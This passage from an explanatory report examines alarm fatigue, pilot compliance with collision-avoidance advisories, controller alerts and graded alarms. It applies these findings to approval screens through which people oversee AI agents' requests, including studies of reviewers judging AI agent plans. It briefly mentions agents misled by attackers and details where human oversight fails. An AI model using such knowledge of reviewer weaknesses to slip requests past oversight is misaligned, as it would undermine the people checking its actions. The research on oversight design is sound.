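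Varying every warning makes it harder to tell which ones are most serious. The HSE wanted operators to distinguish safety-critical alarms from the rest, and people learn such distinctions from consistent signals. If a red background appears at random to keep reviewers alert, it can no longer mark the most dangerous requests. A designer could vary the layout or the symbol and reserve one colour for severity, though Vance and colleagues didn't test such designs.

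### Wearing out a warning nobody has seen

People can habituate to a warning before they first see it. In an online experiment, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019, *The Fog of Warnings*) showed people an ordinary notification many times and then a security warning once. Habituation to the notification carried over to the warning, so people paid less attention to the warning and obeyed it less. The carry-over was stronger when the two looked alike, and the researchers attributed it to this similarity, not to fatigue.

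A longer study with the same title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and an fMRI experiment. It explains the carry-over as unconscious, so it may affect even people who know that a warning is not a notification. Changing how the warning looked or how people had to respond to it reduced the carry-over.

Ancker and colleagues may have seen no decline after new reminders appeared partly because clinicians who had dismissed thousands of similar boxes were habituated to the new ones from the start. That would have left little room for a decline. Ancker and colleagues didn't test this, but they note that the volume of alerts may have masked desensitization.

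Counting the warnings on approval requests isn't enough, because routine prompts that look similar may also wear down attention. A reviewer may see a line about raw invoice rows only once a month. If it appears in a dialog box like the ones the reviewer clicks away when the agent wants to open a web page or rename a folder, those prompts may already have weakened its effect.

### Fewer warnings

If the number and repetition of warnings wear down attention, showing fewer should improve responses to those that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant alerts about drug interactions, after which pharmacists overrode 86% of alerts instead of 93%. The rate could have fallen only because the hospital removed alerts that pharmacists always overrode. Suppose they saw 100 alerts and overrode 93, and the hospital then removed 50 of those 93. They would override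 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, even if they responded to each alert as before. To show that attention had recovered, a study would have to compare responses to the same kinds of alert before and after the change.

Removing the irrelevant alerts is still worthwhile because it saves the time spent dismissing them, and it may also prevent mistakes. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, expert reviewers identified inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts, and the only factor associated with them was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This finding is more informative than a plain override rate because the reviewers judged whether each override was appropriate. But the noncritical alerts may not have caused the inappropriate overrides, since patients on many drugs trigger more alerts and also require harder decisions.

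Experiments that controlled how often people saw a message support the idea more directly. Vance and colleagues describe one by Bravo-Lillo and others (2014), who showed a dialog box at four frequencies and then changed its text. Raising the frequency cut the share of people who noticed the change immediately to a third. In an earlier experiment by mostly the same researchers, only 14% noticed such a change at once after seeing the box many times in quick succession. These were short online tasks that showed messages far more often than people usually see them, but the three-week app experiment found a similar pattern at about five warnings a day.

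Systems that show fewer alerts don't always get better responses. A review of prescribing systems found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the percentage that clinicians overrode, and a later study also found none. One reason may be that a hospital with few alerts doesn't necessarily have useful ones. If a hospital switched off half its alerts at random, the share of useful ones would stay the same, and doctors would have as much reason to ignore them as before. The number itself matters only if people are short of time or have stopped looking at the alerts.

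Removing a frequent warning can also remove useful information. In the intensive care units Drew and colleagues studied, the most common technical message was "Artifact", a silent note that the heart signal was noisy. It appeared 538,277 times, about a fifth of all alarms. If the noise continues, the monitor stops checking for dangerous rhythms, and only then sounds an alarm. Without the silent message, a nurse would lose the chance to fix a loose electrode before the monitor stopped checking.

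Ancker and colleagues suggest cutting repeats of the same alert about the same patient. Similarly, an approval screen could stop showing the line about a file's origin once the reviewer has accepted it. Someone who sends the same report to the same auditor several times a day would then not have to reread the line each time. But an agent can add rows to the report between two requests, or send it to someone new, so the screen would have to show the line again whenever the contents or the recipient changed.

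## What pilots and controllers do with warnings in service

Most participants in the laboratory studies were students with little to lose by ignoring a warning. Airline pilots train for collision warnings and can die if they handle one badly, yet radar records show that many don't follow them. Pilots often explain that they could see the other aircraft. Air traffic controllers also have their own view of the traffic, and they show little sign of a cry-wolf effect even though about half of their alerts are false.

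### How the collision avoidance system works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a device on board large aircraft that works independently of the controllers on the ground. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, describe the steps:

1. Once a second, TCAS sends out a radio signal, and transponders on nearby aircraft reply, usually giving their altitude. The time the reply takes gives the distance.
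2. TCAS projects the paths of both aircraft forward in a straight line and estimates when they will be closest.
3. If a collision is 20 to 48 seconds away, depending on altitude, the crew gets a traffic advisory. A voice says "traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft.
4. If the danger remains 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, the crew gets a resolution advisory (RA), such as "climb, climb", with a display of the vertical speed to aim for. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one crew climbs and the other descends.
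5. The pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. TCAS calculates on the assumption that this starts within five seconds and, for a climb, reaches 1,500 feet per minute.

Like the line about the invoice rows, a resolution advisory comes from a separate source and can contradict the instruction the pilot is following. TCAS has no information about what the controller has told the crew. But the advisory is a command. The closest thing to an independent fact is the traffic display, which shows where the other aircraft is. Pilots may not leave their assigned altitude because of the display alone. According to the *ACAS II Bulletin* (2016), only a resolution advisory authorises that.

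### Two instructions at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL cargo Boeing 757 and a Russian Tu-154 passenger jet were cruising at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Errors at the air traffic control centre had left them on a collision course. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, TCAS instructed them to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew obeyed the controller and the DHL crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided at 34,940 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

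Either instruction would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same one. The Tu-154 had descended about 1,060 feet, so if the DHL aircraft had stayed level, they would have passed with roughly normal vertical separation.

Afterwards, European officials said the Russian crew should have followed TCAS because pilots had to, while Russian officials said their pilots were expected to consider both TCAS and the controller and decide for themselves, according to the German broadcaster DW. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) said that the pilot should follow the resolution advisory. But FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that German investigators found the international regulations ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.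 *Überlingen*, from the aviation blog MiGFlug, says a guide for pilots described TCAS as a "back-up" to air traffic control.

According to MiGFlug, ICAO changed its rule in November 2003 to give a resolution advisory precedence over a controller's instruction. One good reason for this is that TCAS coordinates the two aircraft, so a crew that obeys the controller instead may conflict with a manoeuvre the other crew is already making. Usually no second person is acting on an approval request's annotation, so this reason doesn't justify giving the annotation automatic priority.

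Even with the clearer rule, pilots have sometimes followed a controller instead of TCAS. In June 2011, according to *TCAS RA Survey*, a page on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, a Hahn Air crew over Switzerland followed a controller's clearance to descend while TCAS was instructing them to climb. They passed another aircraft with a separation of 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. Both pilots were experienced managers at the company, whose procedures required them to follow TCAS, and investigators found no explanation.

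Engineers also changed the software. TCAS can reverse its instructions during an encounter, but at Überlingen it kept calculating as if the Russian crew were climbing as instructed. AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009) explains that version 7.1 monitors whether pilots are complying and takes this into account when deciding whether to reverse. The recorder behind an approval screen might likewise have to allow for a reviewer who approves a file despite its warning.

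### How often pilots comply

Kuchar and Drumm report on 1,725 resolution advisories in the Boston area from June 2005 to January 2006. Of the pilots instructed to climb, only 13% responded as quickly and strongly as assumed in the design of TCAS. Another 63% moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and 24% moved the opposite way.

In a later European study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used 12 months of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours. They assessed first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and scored the pilots' responses in two ways. The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory requires. The lenient method allows five seconds for the pilot to react, a normal rate of acceleration after that, and some measurement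 error.

| Advisory | Number | Followed (strict) | Opposite (strict) | Followed (lenient) | Opposite (lenient) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 18% | 30% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 6% | 34% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 42% | 63% | 0% |
| All three | 1,029 | 38% | 34% | 55% | 1% |

(The lenient percentages use the study's breakdown by vertical speed, which includes every level-off advisory. Its summary omits 135 of them but gives the same overall rate.)

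The strict and lenient methods differ most on opposite responses. A pilot climbing at 2,500 feet per minute might be told to level off, react after five seconds and then manoeuvre exactly as expected. Three seconds into the manoeuvre, the aircraft would still be climbing at about 1,050 feet per minute, which the strict method can count as flying the wrong way. The lenient method is therefore probably fairer, but even by that method pilots followed only about a third of climb and descend advisories. In most other cases, they responded weakly in the right direction or did not respond.

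The higher compliance with level-off advisories may be weak evidence of TCAS's influence, because the pilot already intends to level off. These advisories typically appear when an aircraft is quickly approaching its assigned altitude and another is flying at the next level. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often delay their response until they reach the altitude the controller assigned.

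Climb and descend advisories are more likely to conflict with the controller's instruction. Of 38 aircraft in level flight that were told to climb or descend, only two followed the advisory by the lenient method, and 24 showed no response. Most of these crews had presumably been assigned the altitude they were flying at. The sample is small, though, and some crews may have seen the other aircraft passing safely above or below. A single average hides such differences. Londner and Moss (2017) warn in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that simulations that treat all encounters alike can underestimate the risk in encounters where pilots are least likely to respond.

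Slowness doesn't explain all the missing responses. Among pilots who hadn't responded to a climb advisory after eight seconds, 22 were still under the advisory four seconds later, and none of them had started to follow it.

Habituation is also an unlikely explanation in Europe, because resolution advisories are so rare there. The radar study recorded 1,256 initial advisories, about one for every 7,000 flight hours, so an airline pilot could easily go several years without one. The Boston area had one for every 116 flight hours, partly because American controllers more often let pilots keep their own distance by eye. Habituation is more plausible there. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) reports that some aviation organisations wanted fewer advisories that seem unnecessary.

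Nobody has randomly withheld TCAS advisories on real flights, so the radar data can't show how many pilots would have made the same manoeuvre without one. This is a particular problem for level-off advisories, because the pilot often intends to level off anyway.

The safety benefit of following advisories is hard to measure. In close encounters with a single climb or descend advisory, aircraft passed an average of about 454 feet apart vertically when the pilot followed it, 312 feet when the response was too weak and 226 feet when it was opposite, by the strict method. These differences are what one would expect if following advisories helps, but pilots followed the advisory in only five of the 38 cases. Pilots also chose how to respond, so the encounters may have differed from the start. For example, a pilot who misjudged the other aircraft's path might both ignore the advisory and be unusually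 close to that aircraft.

### The reasons pilots give

About 3,800 pilots from 90 countries answered a EUROCONTROL survey about the five years up to 2017. About 36% had received a resolution advisory, and 15% of those had failed to follow at least one. The survey's analysts estimated from the number of events that pilots fail to follow about 11% of advisories. This seems to contradict the radar study, in which pilots did not correctly follow 45% of advisories even by the lenient method.

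Most of the difference between the survey and the radar data concerns weak responses. Blajev and Drozdowski, in *TCAS RA not followed*, report that pilots made no manoeuvre in 46% of the cases where they said they had not followed an advisory. They manoeuvred less than required in 35%, more than required in 13%, and in the opposite direction in 6%. Given the 11% estimate, weak responses would make up about 4% of all advisories, compared with 31% in the radar data. The gap is much smaller for absent or opposite responses, at about 6% compared with 10%. Many pilots probably think they have followed an advisory when they have climbed late or gently. The two groups of pilots also differed, since the survey was voluntary and worldwide.

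The most common reason for not following an advisory, given in 45% of cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was avoiding it by sight. Another 15% said the advisory ended before they could respond, and 11% were close to the ground. Only 5% said they didn't trust TCAS. Many of these pilots seem to have weighed the warning against what they could see and relied on their own sight.

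EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, doesn't accept this reason. Under its current rule, crews must respond at once, even in clear weather, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the advisory. Looking outside is therefore a less conclusive check than the temperature image in Manzey and colleagues' experiments.

Seeing the other aircraft probably explains more of the failures to follow advisories at low altitude than at high altitude. In the survey, 46% of the advisories that pilots didn't follow came below 3,000 feet, compared with 14% of those they followed. But Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots also failed to follow many advisories at high altitude, where aircraft close in on each other faster and are harder to spot. Some pilots may also have explained their decision differently after the event than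 they would have at the time. The pilots in Mosier and Skitka's engine-fire experiment remembered confirming indicators that had not been there.

*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) tested several ways to improve compliance. Pilots complied fully in 68% of experimental runs, although they complied for an average of 96.6% of an advisory's duration. A training programme was effective, but changing the traffic display made no significant difference. Automating the response made full compliance more common, but greatly reduced the percentage of compliance with crossing climbs, in which an aircraft climbs through the other one's altitude.

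Training does not always work. Before version 7.1, nearly two-thirds of European resolution advisories told pilots to "adjust vertical speed", which always meant reducing it. European specialists told AeroSafety World that reminding pilots of this had not solved the problem by itself. How pilots practise may matter more. In the survey, 58% of pilots who hadn't followed an advisory had been warned in training that one was coming, compared with 46% of those who had followed one. This is only an association, but a possible explanation is that an expected exercise teaches the manoeuvre without teaching pilots to drop what they are doing. An organisation could test its reviewers by mixing unannounced unsafe requests with real ones.

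Pilots can also lose resolution advisories without noticing. Michalski and Drozdowski checked 122,068 airline flights and found 696 that spent at least five minutes above about 10,000 feet with the collision avoidance system in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. They believe most of these crews had selected the mode by mistake. The display still shows nearby aircraft in this mode, so nothing obvious is missing.

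### When two displays disagree

Pilots have a rule for which source to follow when they get a collision warning, but they also have to resolve conflicts between other sources. In *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts*, 108 airline, corporate and general aviation pilots described conflicting information about weather, traffic and navigation. The most common conflicts were about weather, typically between a certified panel instrument and an uncertified app on an electronic flight bag, a portable device that pilots carry.

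Most pilots trusted the certified system because they considered it accurate, reliable and up to date, and because they knew about its source. They also said they acted on it because under their training and the rules they were supposed to use it, and because it showed the greater hazard. Skitka's students made similar choices in the reactor scenario, where they tended to side with whichever source indicated that action was needed. The pilots' preference for the greater hazard also makes their answers hard to interpret, because a pilot who avoids a storm shown on the certified display may trust that display or may avoid any storm that appears on either one. A fair test would also need cases in which the uncertified app showed the danger and the certified display showed clear weather.

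Most approval screens give reviewers less information than a pilot has. A pilot knows which instrument is certified, but a reviewer may not know who built the recorder, how often it is wrong or whether company policy is to follow it.

### Warnings about the ground

Ground-proximity warnings are meant to stop crews from flying into terrain. The early systems relied on a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below. They could therefore warn too late of a steep slope ahead or sound during a safe approach over rising ground. A pilot who had experienced such false alarms had a reason to check the other instruments before pulling up, but when the warning was real, checking took time the crew needed to avoid the terrain.

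Newer systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, so they can detect terrain ahead. Better terrain data can prevent false alarms and allow earlier warnings. If pilots now respond better, it may be because they trust the warnings more or because they have more time to respond. Comparing the years before and after the change can't distinguish between these explanations.

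*Modeling operator responses to alerts* (2009) used incident reports about these warnings to test two models of how pilots respond. The reports contradicted the first model. The researchers then developed the second to explain the same reports, so its fit to them is weak support. They also found it consistent with earlier results about alerts. Incident reports are also limited because pilots who respond promptly and continue safely may have less reason to file one.

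### Why controllers showed little cry-wolf effect

A conflict alert appears on a controller's radar screen when the computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long the response took and whether the aircraft came closer than the required separation.

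Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones, or more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

The usual explanation is that controllers continuously watch the aircraft's positions and altitudes, so they can judge an alert for themselves and often notice a conflict before it. Their early actions support this explanation, as does a comparison with the students in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Those students slowed down considerably when 56% of their alarms were true, close to the controllers' 53%, but they had to check each alarm against a gauge that was deliberately hard to read.

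But the students also differed from the controllers in training and in what was at stake. All the controllers had the radar picture, so the study couldn't test what would happen without it. With only five facilities, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. Facilities with more false alerts might also have had other features that kept controllers attentive.

If a controller tells an aircraft to turn before an alert appears, the radar will show a turn even if the controller ignores the alert. Controllers could therefore ignore every alert and still appear to respond to many of them. Good separation at these facilities is better evidence that the controllers were watching the traffic than that the alerts influenced them.

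The false-alert rate may not have been high enough to discourage controllers, either. In the laboratory study by Getty and colleagues, most people responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true. Other estimates for air traffic control are higher than 47%. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route facilities and 91% of warnings about aircraft flying too low were nuisance alerts. These estimates are partly based on how often and how quickly controllers responded, so using them to show that nuisance alerts reduce responses would be circular. An alert can also be a nuisance without being false, for instance if the controller has already dealt with the conflict.

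A West African system issued 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months, about one a day, and experts judged 313 of them false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). The result from the five facilities does not show that controllers would still respond to the two true alerts.

Reviewers who approve an agent's requests usually have less information apart from the warning than controllers do. A controller follows the traffic throughout a shift and may see a conflict developing before any alert. A reviewer may know nothing about report.csv until the agent asks to send it, and then see only its name, the recipient and the recorder's line.

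## What the annotation says

A reviewer deciding about report.csv has little other information, so the decision depends heavily on how the recorder's line is worded. The table shows six possible wordings.

| Form | Line on the screen | What the reviewer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Bare fact | "report.csv contains 412 individual invoice rows." | Whether this is true, whether it breaks the instruction about summary totals, and whether to refuse |
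| Fact with its source | "File log, 14:02: agent copied 412 rows from invoices.xlsx to report.csv." | The same, but the reviewer can look up the log |
| Probability | "64% chance that this request breaks your instructions." | Whether 64% is enough to refuse |
| Graded alarm | "Amber: this request may break your instructions." | How often amber is right, and whether that is enough |
| Verdict | "Unsafe: this request breaks your instructions." | Whether to believe it |
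| Command | "Refuse this request." | Whether to obey |

The 64% comes from the earlier example in which the line about 412 rows appeared beside nine bad requests and five good ones. (Skitka's "Verify" prompt fits none of these forms, because it contained no information about the event.)

An annotation that states a fact requires only an accurate record. One that gives a verdict also requires a correct reading of the user's instruction. If it gives a command, such as "Refuse this request", the designer must also decide in advance, for every user, how the harm of a wrong approval compares with that of a wrong refusal.

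Facts also stay accurate when bad requests become more common. If they became ten times as common, the line about 412 rows would still be true. But about 95% of the requests with that line would then deserve refusal, so a screen that still showed 64% would be wrong.

Whether an annotation should state a fact or a verdict depends on whether the person or the machine is better at drawing the conclusion, and on whether people who see a verdict still think for themselves. Suppose the recorder describes files correctly 95% of the time, and a program correctly compares the description with the user's instruction 90% of the time. The program's verdicts are then right about 86% of the time, ignoring cases where two errors cancel out. A reviewer who sees only the description and applies the instruction correctly 98% of the time will be right in 93% of cases. One who applies it correctly 75% of the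 time will be right in only 71%, and would do better to follow the verdict.

### Status and command displays

Ice on an aircraft's wing or tailplane can cause a stall, a loss of lift that can lead to loss of control. Recovery from a tailplane stall is largely the opposite of recovery from a wing stall, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make things worse.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared two displays for handling in-flight icing. A status display showed where the ice was and left the response to the pilot, while a command display recommended a response. Nine commercial pilots flew with each display and nine with neither. Each pilot made 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The displays were right 70% of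 the time. The simulator also reproduced the shaking that ice causes, so the pilots had some evidence besides the displays.

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) gives stall rates of 30% without a display, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. These figures don't separate the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder report that inaccurate information did more harm with the command display, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

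At 70% accuracy, these rates average about 39%, which is worse than having no display. The displays would have had to be right about 83% of the time to do as well as no display. Wickens and Dixon estimated that threshold at 70% for automated aids in general. The calculation assumes that the accurate and inaccurate cases were equally difficult, and it is only a rough guide because each group had nine pilots.

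Pilots also did worse with a wrong status display than with no display. Similarly, a false line about a file's contents in an approval request can do harm even if it contains no verdict. The status display may have had an advantage over a command because pilots still had to choose a response, which gave them a chance to notice that the aircraft wasn't behaving as the display implied. But the experiment doesn't compare raw evidence with a conclusion, since "ice on the tailplane" is already a diagnosis.

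A status display also requires the pilot to know what to do about the ice. In a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, Bragg and colleagues found gaps and misconceptions in their understanding of icing. A pilot who misunderstands how to recover could respond badly even when the status display is accurate.

Sarter and Schroeder prefer status displays in high-risk fields unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues are more favourable to commands. They suggest that a command may be better when a pilot has to act immediately, even at the risk of sometimes acting wrongly, and a status display may be better when there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious. The collision avoidance system TCAS gives pilots seconds to respond, which favours a command. An approval request can usually wait, so the case for a status display is stronger.

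### Confidence in each case

An overall reliability figure doesn't help a person decide which pieces of advice to follow. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether more specific information would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid for detecting and handling ice. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated indication of its confidence.

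The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

Such information can help a pilot decide when to follow an aid. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time in half of all cases and 50% of the time in the other half, while the pilot's own judgement is right 70% of the time in both. A pilot who knows only that the aid is right 70% of the time overall gains nothing by following it. But a pilot who can tell the two kinds of case apart can follow the aid in the first kind and use their own judgement in the second, and will be right 80% of the time.

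Some of the benefit in the cockpit probably won't carry over to approval requests. A pilot can feel that a recovery isn't working and try the opposite, but a reviewer who has let an agent email the invoices can't get them back. The confidence figure also has to be accurate for individual cases, and it may be just as high as usual when attackers have misled the agent.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, shows confidence as a few colours or words instead of a number. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the idea in 1988. They tested it on only four people, and it helped only when the workload was high.

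A detector gives each case a score, which determines the alarm's grade. An ordinary alarm sounds when the score passes a single cut-off. Designers of graded alarms usually keep that cut-off and add one or more stricter ones. The total number of alerts then stays the same, but alerts in some colours are correct much more often than alerts in others.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared an ordinary alarm with two graded ones. Forty-four students worked in a simulated chemical plant like the one in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, but they couldn't check the alerts. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty. All three alarms used the same detector, and each produced 68 alerts, of which about 29 were true.

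| Alarm system | Colour of alert | Alerts | Share true | Alerts the students acted on |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two grades | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three grades | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two grades than with the ordinary alarm, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed didn't differ significantly, though the study may have been too small to detect a difference. If students chose at random among alerts of the same colour, the table implies about 14 missed faults with the ordinary alarm, 13 with two grades and 10 with three.

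Ignoring the yellow alerts was the right policy in this experiment. Students lost two points for either kind of error, so an alert was worth acting on only if it was more likely true than false. Someone who followed this rule would make 30 errors with the ordinary alarm, by ignoring it completely, and 18 with two grades of alert. Adding a third grade would still leave 18 errors, because an amber alert is as likely to be true as false. The third grade may have helped the students by making it more obvious which alerts to ignore.

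The same behaviour could be a serious mistake with approval requests, where a wrong approval may be far worse than a wrong refusal. Reviewers who learned to treat yellow like green would approve requests they should refuse.

An earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey gave similar results. According to Wiczorek and colleagues, participants acted on about 70% of ordinary alarms. When alerts came in two grades, participants acted on 99% of red alerts but only 31% of yellow ones, and on fewer alerts overall. The cry-wolf effect remained, but mainly for the alerts least likely to be true.

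People may simplify a complicated scale for themselves. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) gave some participants the three-grade alarm and others an ordinary alarm with a stricter cut-off, which in effect left out the yellow alerts. Ten of the 14 people with three grades ignored nearly all the yellow alerts. Those with the stricter alarm almost always followed it and missed the fewest faults of any group. The alarm itself missed more faults than the others did, but the participants more than made up for this by acting on its warnings.

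A designer could therefore leave out the lowest grade. Zirk and colleagues doubt that many would, because designers may be held responsible for a fault that their system didn't flag. They consider the three-grade alarm a reasonable compromise. They also note that grades are most useful when people can't easily check an alert. The annotation's colour therefore adds less if a reviewer can read what report.csv contains.

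Other studies have found no benefit from graded warnings. Wickens and Colcombe found that a three-level alert about nearby aircraft was no better than a two-level one. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), graduate students searched images of baggage for forbidden items. When the aid was right 90% of the time, their sensitivity was 1.87 with a graded alarm, lower than the aid's own 2.56 and significantly lower than with an ordinary alarm. At 70% and 80% there was no significant difference. There were only six students at each level of reliability, so the result is a reason to test graded alarms on reliable systems before ruling them out.

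### Evidence or a verdict for people who check AI output

Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that an AI's explanations could make people more likely to accept its advice even when the advice was wrong. More recent experiments have separated the evidence an AI collects from its conclusion.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) is a Google DeepMind study in which people judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a judgement with a confidence level. It judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average person working alone.

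The researchers then looked at the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of them. They tested ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different versions of the fact-checker's output. The table shows the results for four of the groups.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the fact-checker was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
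|---|---:|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and judgement | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| The same, with confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |

Only the search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The accuracies for the group without help imply an overall accuracy of about 67%, so one of the reported numbers is probably wrong. People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and judgement did better when the fact-checker was right, but lost this advantage when it was wrong.

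Wrong judgements significantly reduced accuracy when shown with a confidence figure, but not when shown alone. In McGuirl and Sarter's experiment, by contrast, confidence information helped. One possible reason for the difference is that their pilots could see whether a response was working. Another is that Jain and colleagues looked only at cases where confidence was low, so the figure couldn't help people separate strong advice from weak.

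The improvement from quotations is also only modest evidence that they help. The study compared nine displays with no help, so one could have produced a difference this large by chance. The benefit disappeared in a later round, when participants had more practice. By then, people without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly. Quotations made no significant difference on the difficult ones, and showing the full output with its judgement and confidence made people less accurate than no help.

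Choosing sentences on which the fact-checker performed badly also put verdicts at a disadvantage. Jain and colleagues report that some other displays did better than quotations when the fact-checker was more confident. As an invented example, suppose that people who saw the reasoning and judgement were right 50% of the time when the fact-checker was wrong. If the other accuracies in the table stayed the same, this display would do better than quotations once the fact-checker was right more than about 68% of the time.

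Overall, the fact-checker was right far more often than that, 87.7% of the time. At that accuracy, people shown its reasoning and judgement would be right only about 82% of the time in this example, so the fact-checker would do better alone. More generally, a verdict accurate enough to follow in most cases may be accurate enough to act on without a reviewer. A reviewer is most useful when the verdict is wrong, which is also when showing the verdict does the most harm.

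In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found this pattern on a wider range of tasks, including judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Some worked alone. Others saw either up to three possible answers from an AI, each with a short reason, or a task the AI had divided into smaller questions and partly answered.

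The researchers combined the answers of three people on each item. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the possible answers and 64.5% with the partly answered questions. On items that the AI model got wrong by itself, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the possible answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the partly answered questions.

People without help correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe agent plans. Their accuracy on these plans fell to 81.2% with the possible answers and 84.9% with the partly answered questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose. If calling a plan safe counts as approving it, people approved about 10% of unsafe plans without help, 19% with the possible answers, and 15% with the partly answered questions. Both kinds of help made people more likely to approve plans, but these figures alone don't show whether people also became worse at telling safe plans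 from unsafe ones.

Showing several answers did not stop people from accepting wrong ones. When the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of tasks about deceptive AI and 16% of the time on a set about values. The answers appeared in random order without confidence figures, so people weren't simply choosing the first answer or the one with the highest number.

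Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause. The two kinds of help also came from different AI models, so differences between them may be due to the models. No group saw evidence without the AI's answers, so the results are a warning about showing people conclusions but don't directly test whether facts work better.

Reviewers may also be able to improve on the AI in only a few cases. Shi and colleagues found that unaided people were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of items. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the share was 8.9%, and combining human and AI judgements improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. If a verdict discourages people from disagreeing in those cases, most of the benefit of asking them is lost.

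### Who can draw the conclusion

For the invoice request, a fact is more useful than a verdict. The user gave the instruction about summary totals and knows whether the auditor has since asked for the full invoices, which the recorder doesn't. A program that labels the request unsafe could easily miss such a change, but a user who sees the statement about 412 rows can take the change into account.

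Other facts are much harder to use. Suppose an agent asks to install a software package, and the screen shows "the publisher registered this account two hours ago". A programmer may recognise a common sign of a malicious package, but someone who uses the agent to organise family photographs may not know why the account's age matters. For that person, a verdict from a good malware scanner would probably be more useful, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

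Facts also take longer to use than verdicts. If comparing a fact with the original instruction takes 30 seconds and reading a verdict takes five, a reviewer with 59 flagged requests would spend about half an hour on the facts and five minutes on the verdicts. Half an hour may be reasonable for requests to send out confidential files, but not for requests to rename folders.

Jain and colleagues' results suggest that showing people both the evidence and a conclusion can fail to prevent errors. Some people followed the fact-checker's wrong judgements even though its quotations were on the same screen as its conclusion and reasoning.

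## Placement, interruption and required responses

After choosing the wording of the line about report.csv, a designer has to decide how to show it to the reviewer. It could appear in grey text under the file name or in its own window, or the approve button could stay locked until the reviewer responds to it. Computer-security researchers have compared designs like these, sometimes in people's own browsers. Most counted how many people stopped because of a warning, but not how many of those people had no reason to stop.

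### Putting together what people have to compare

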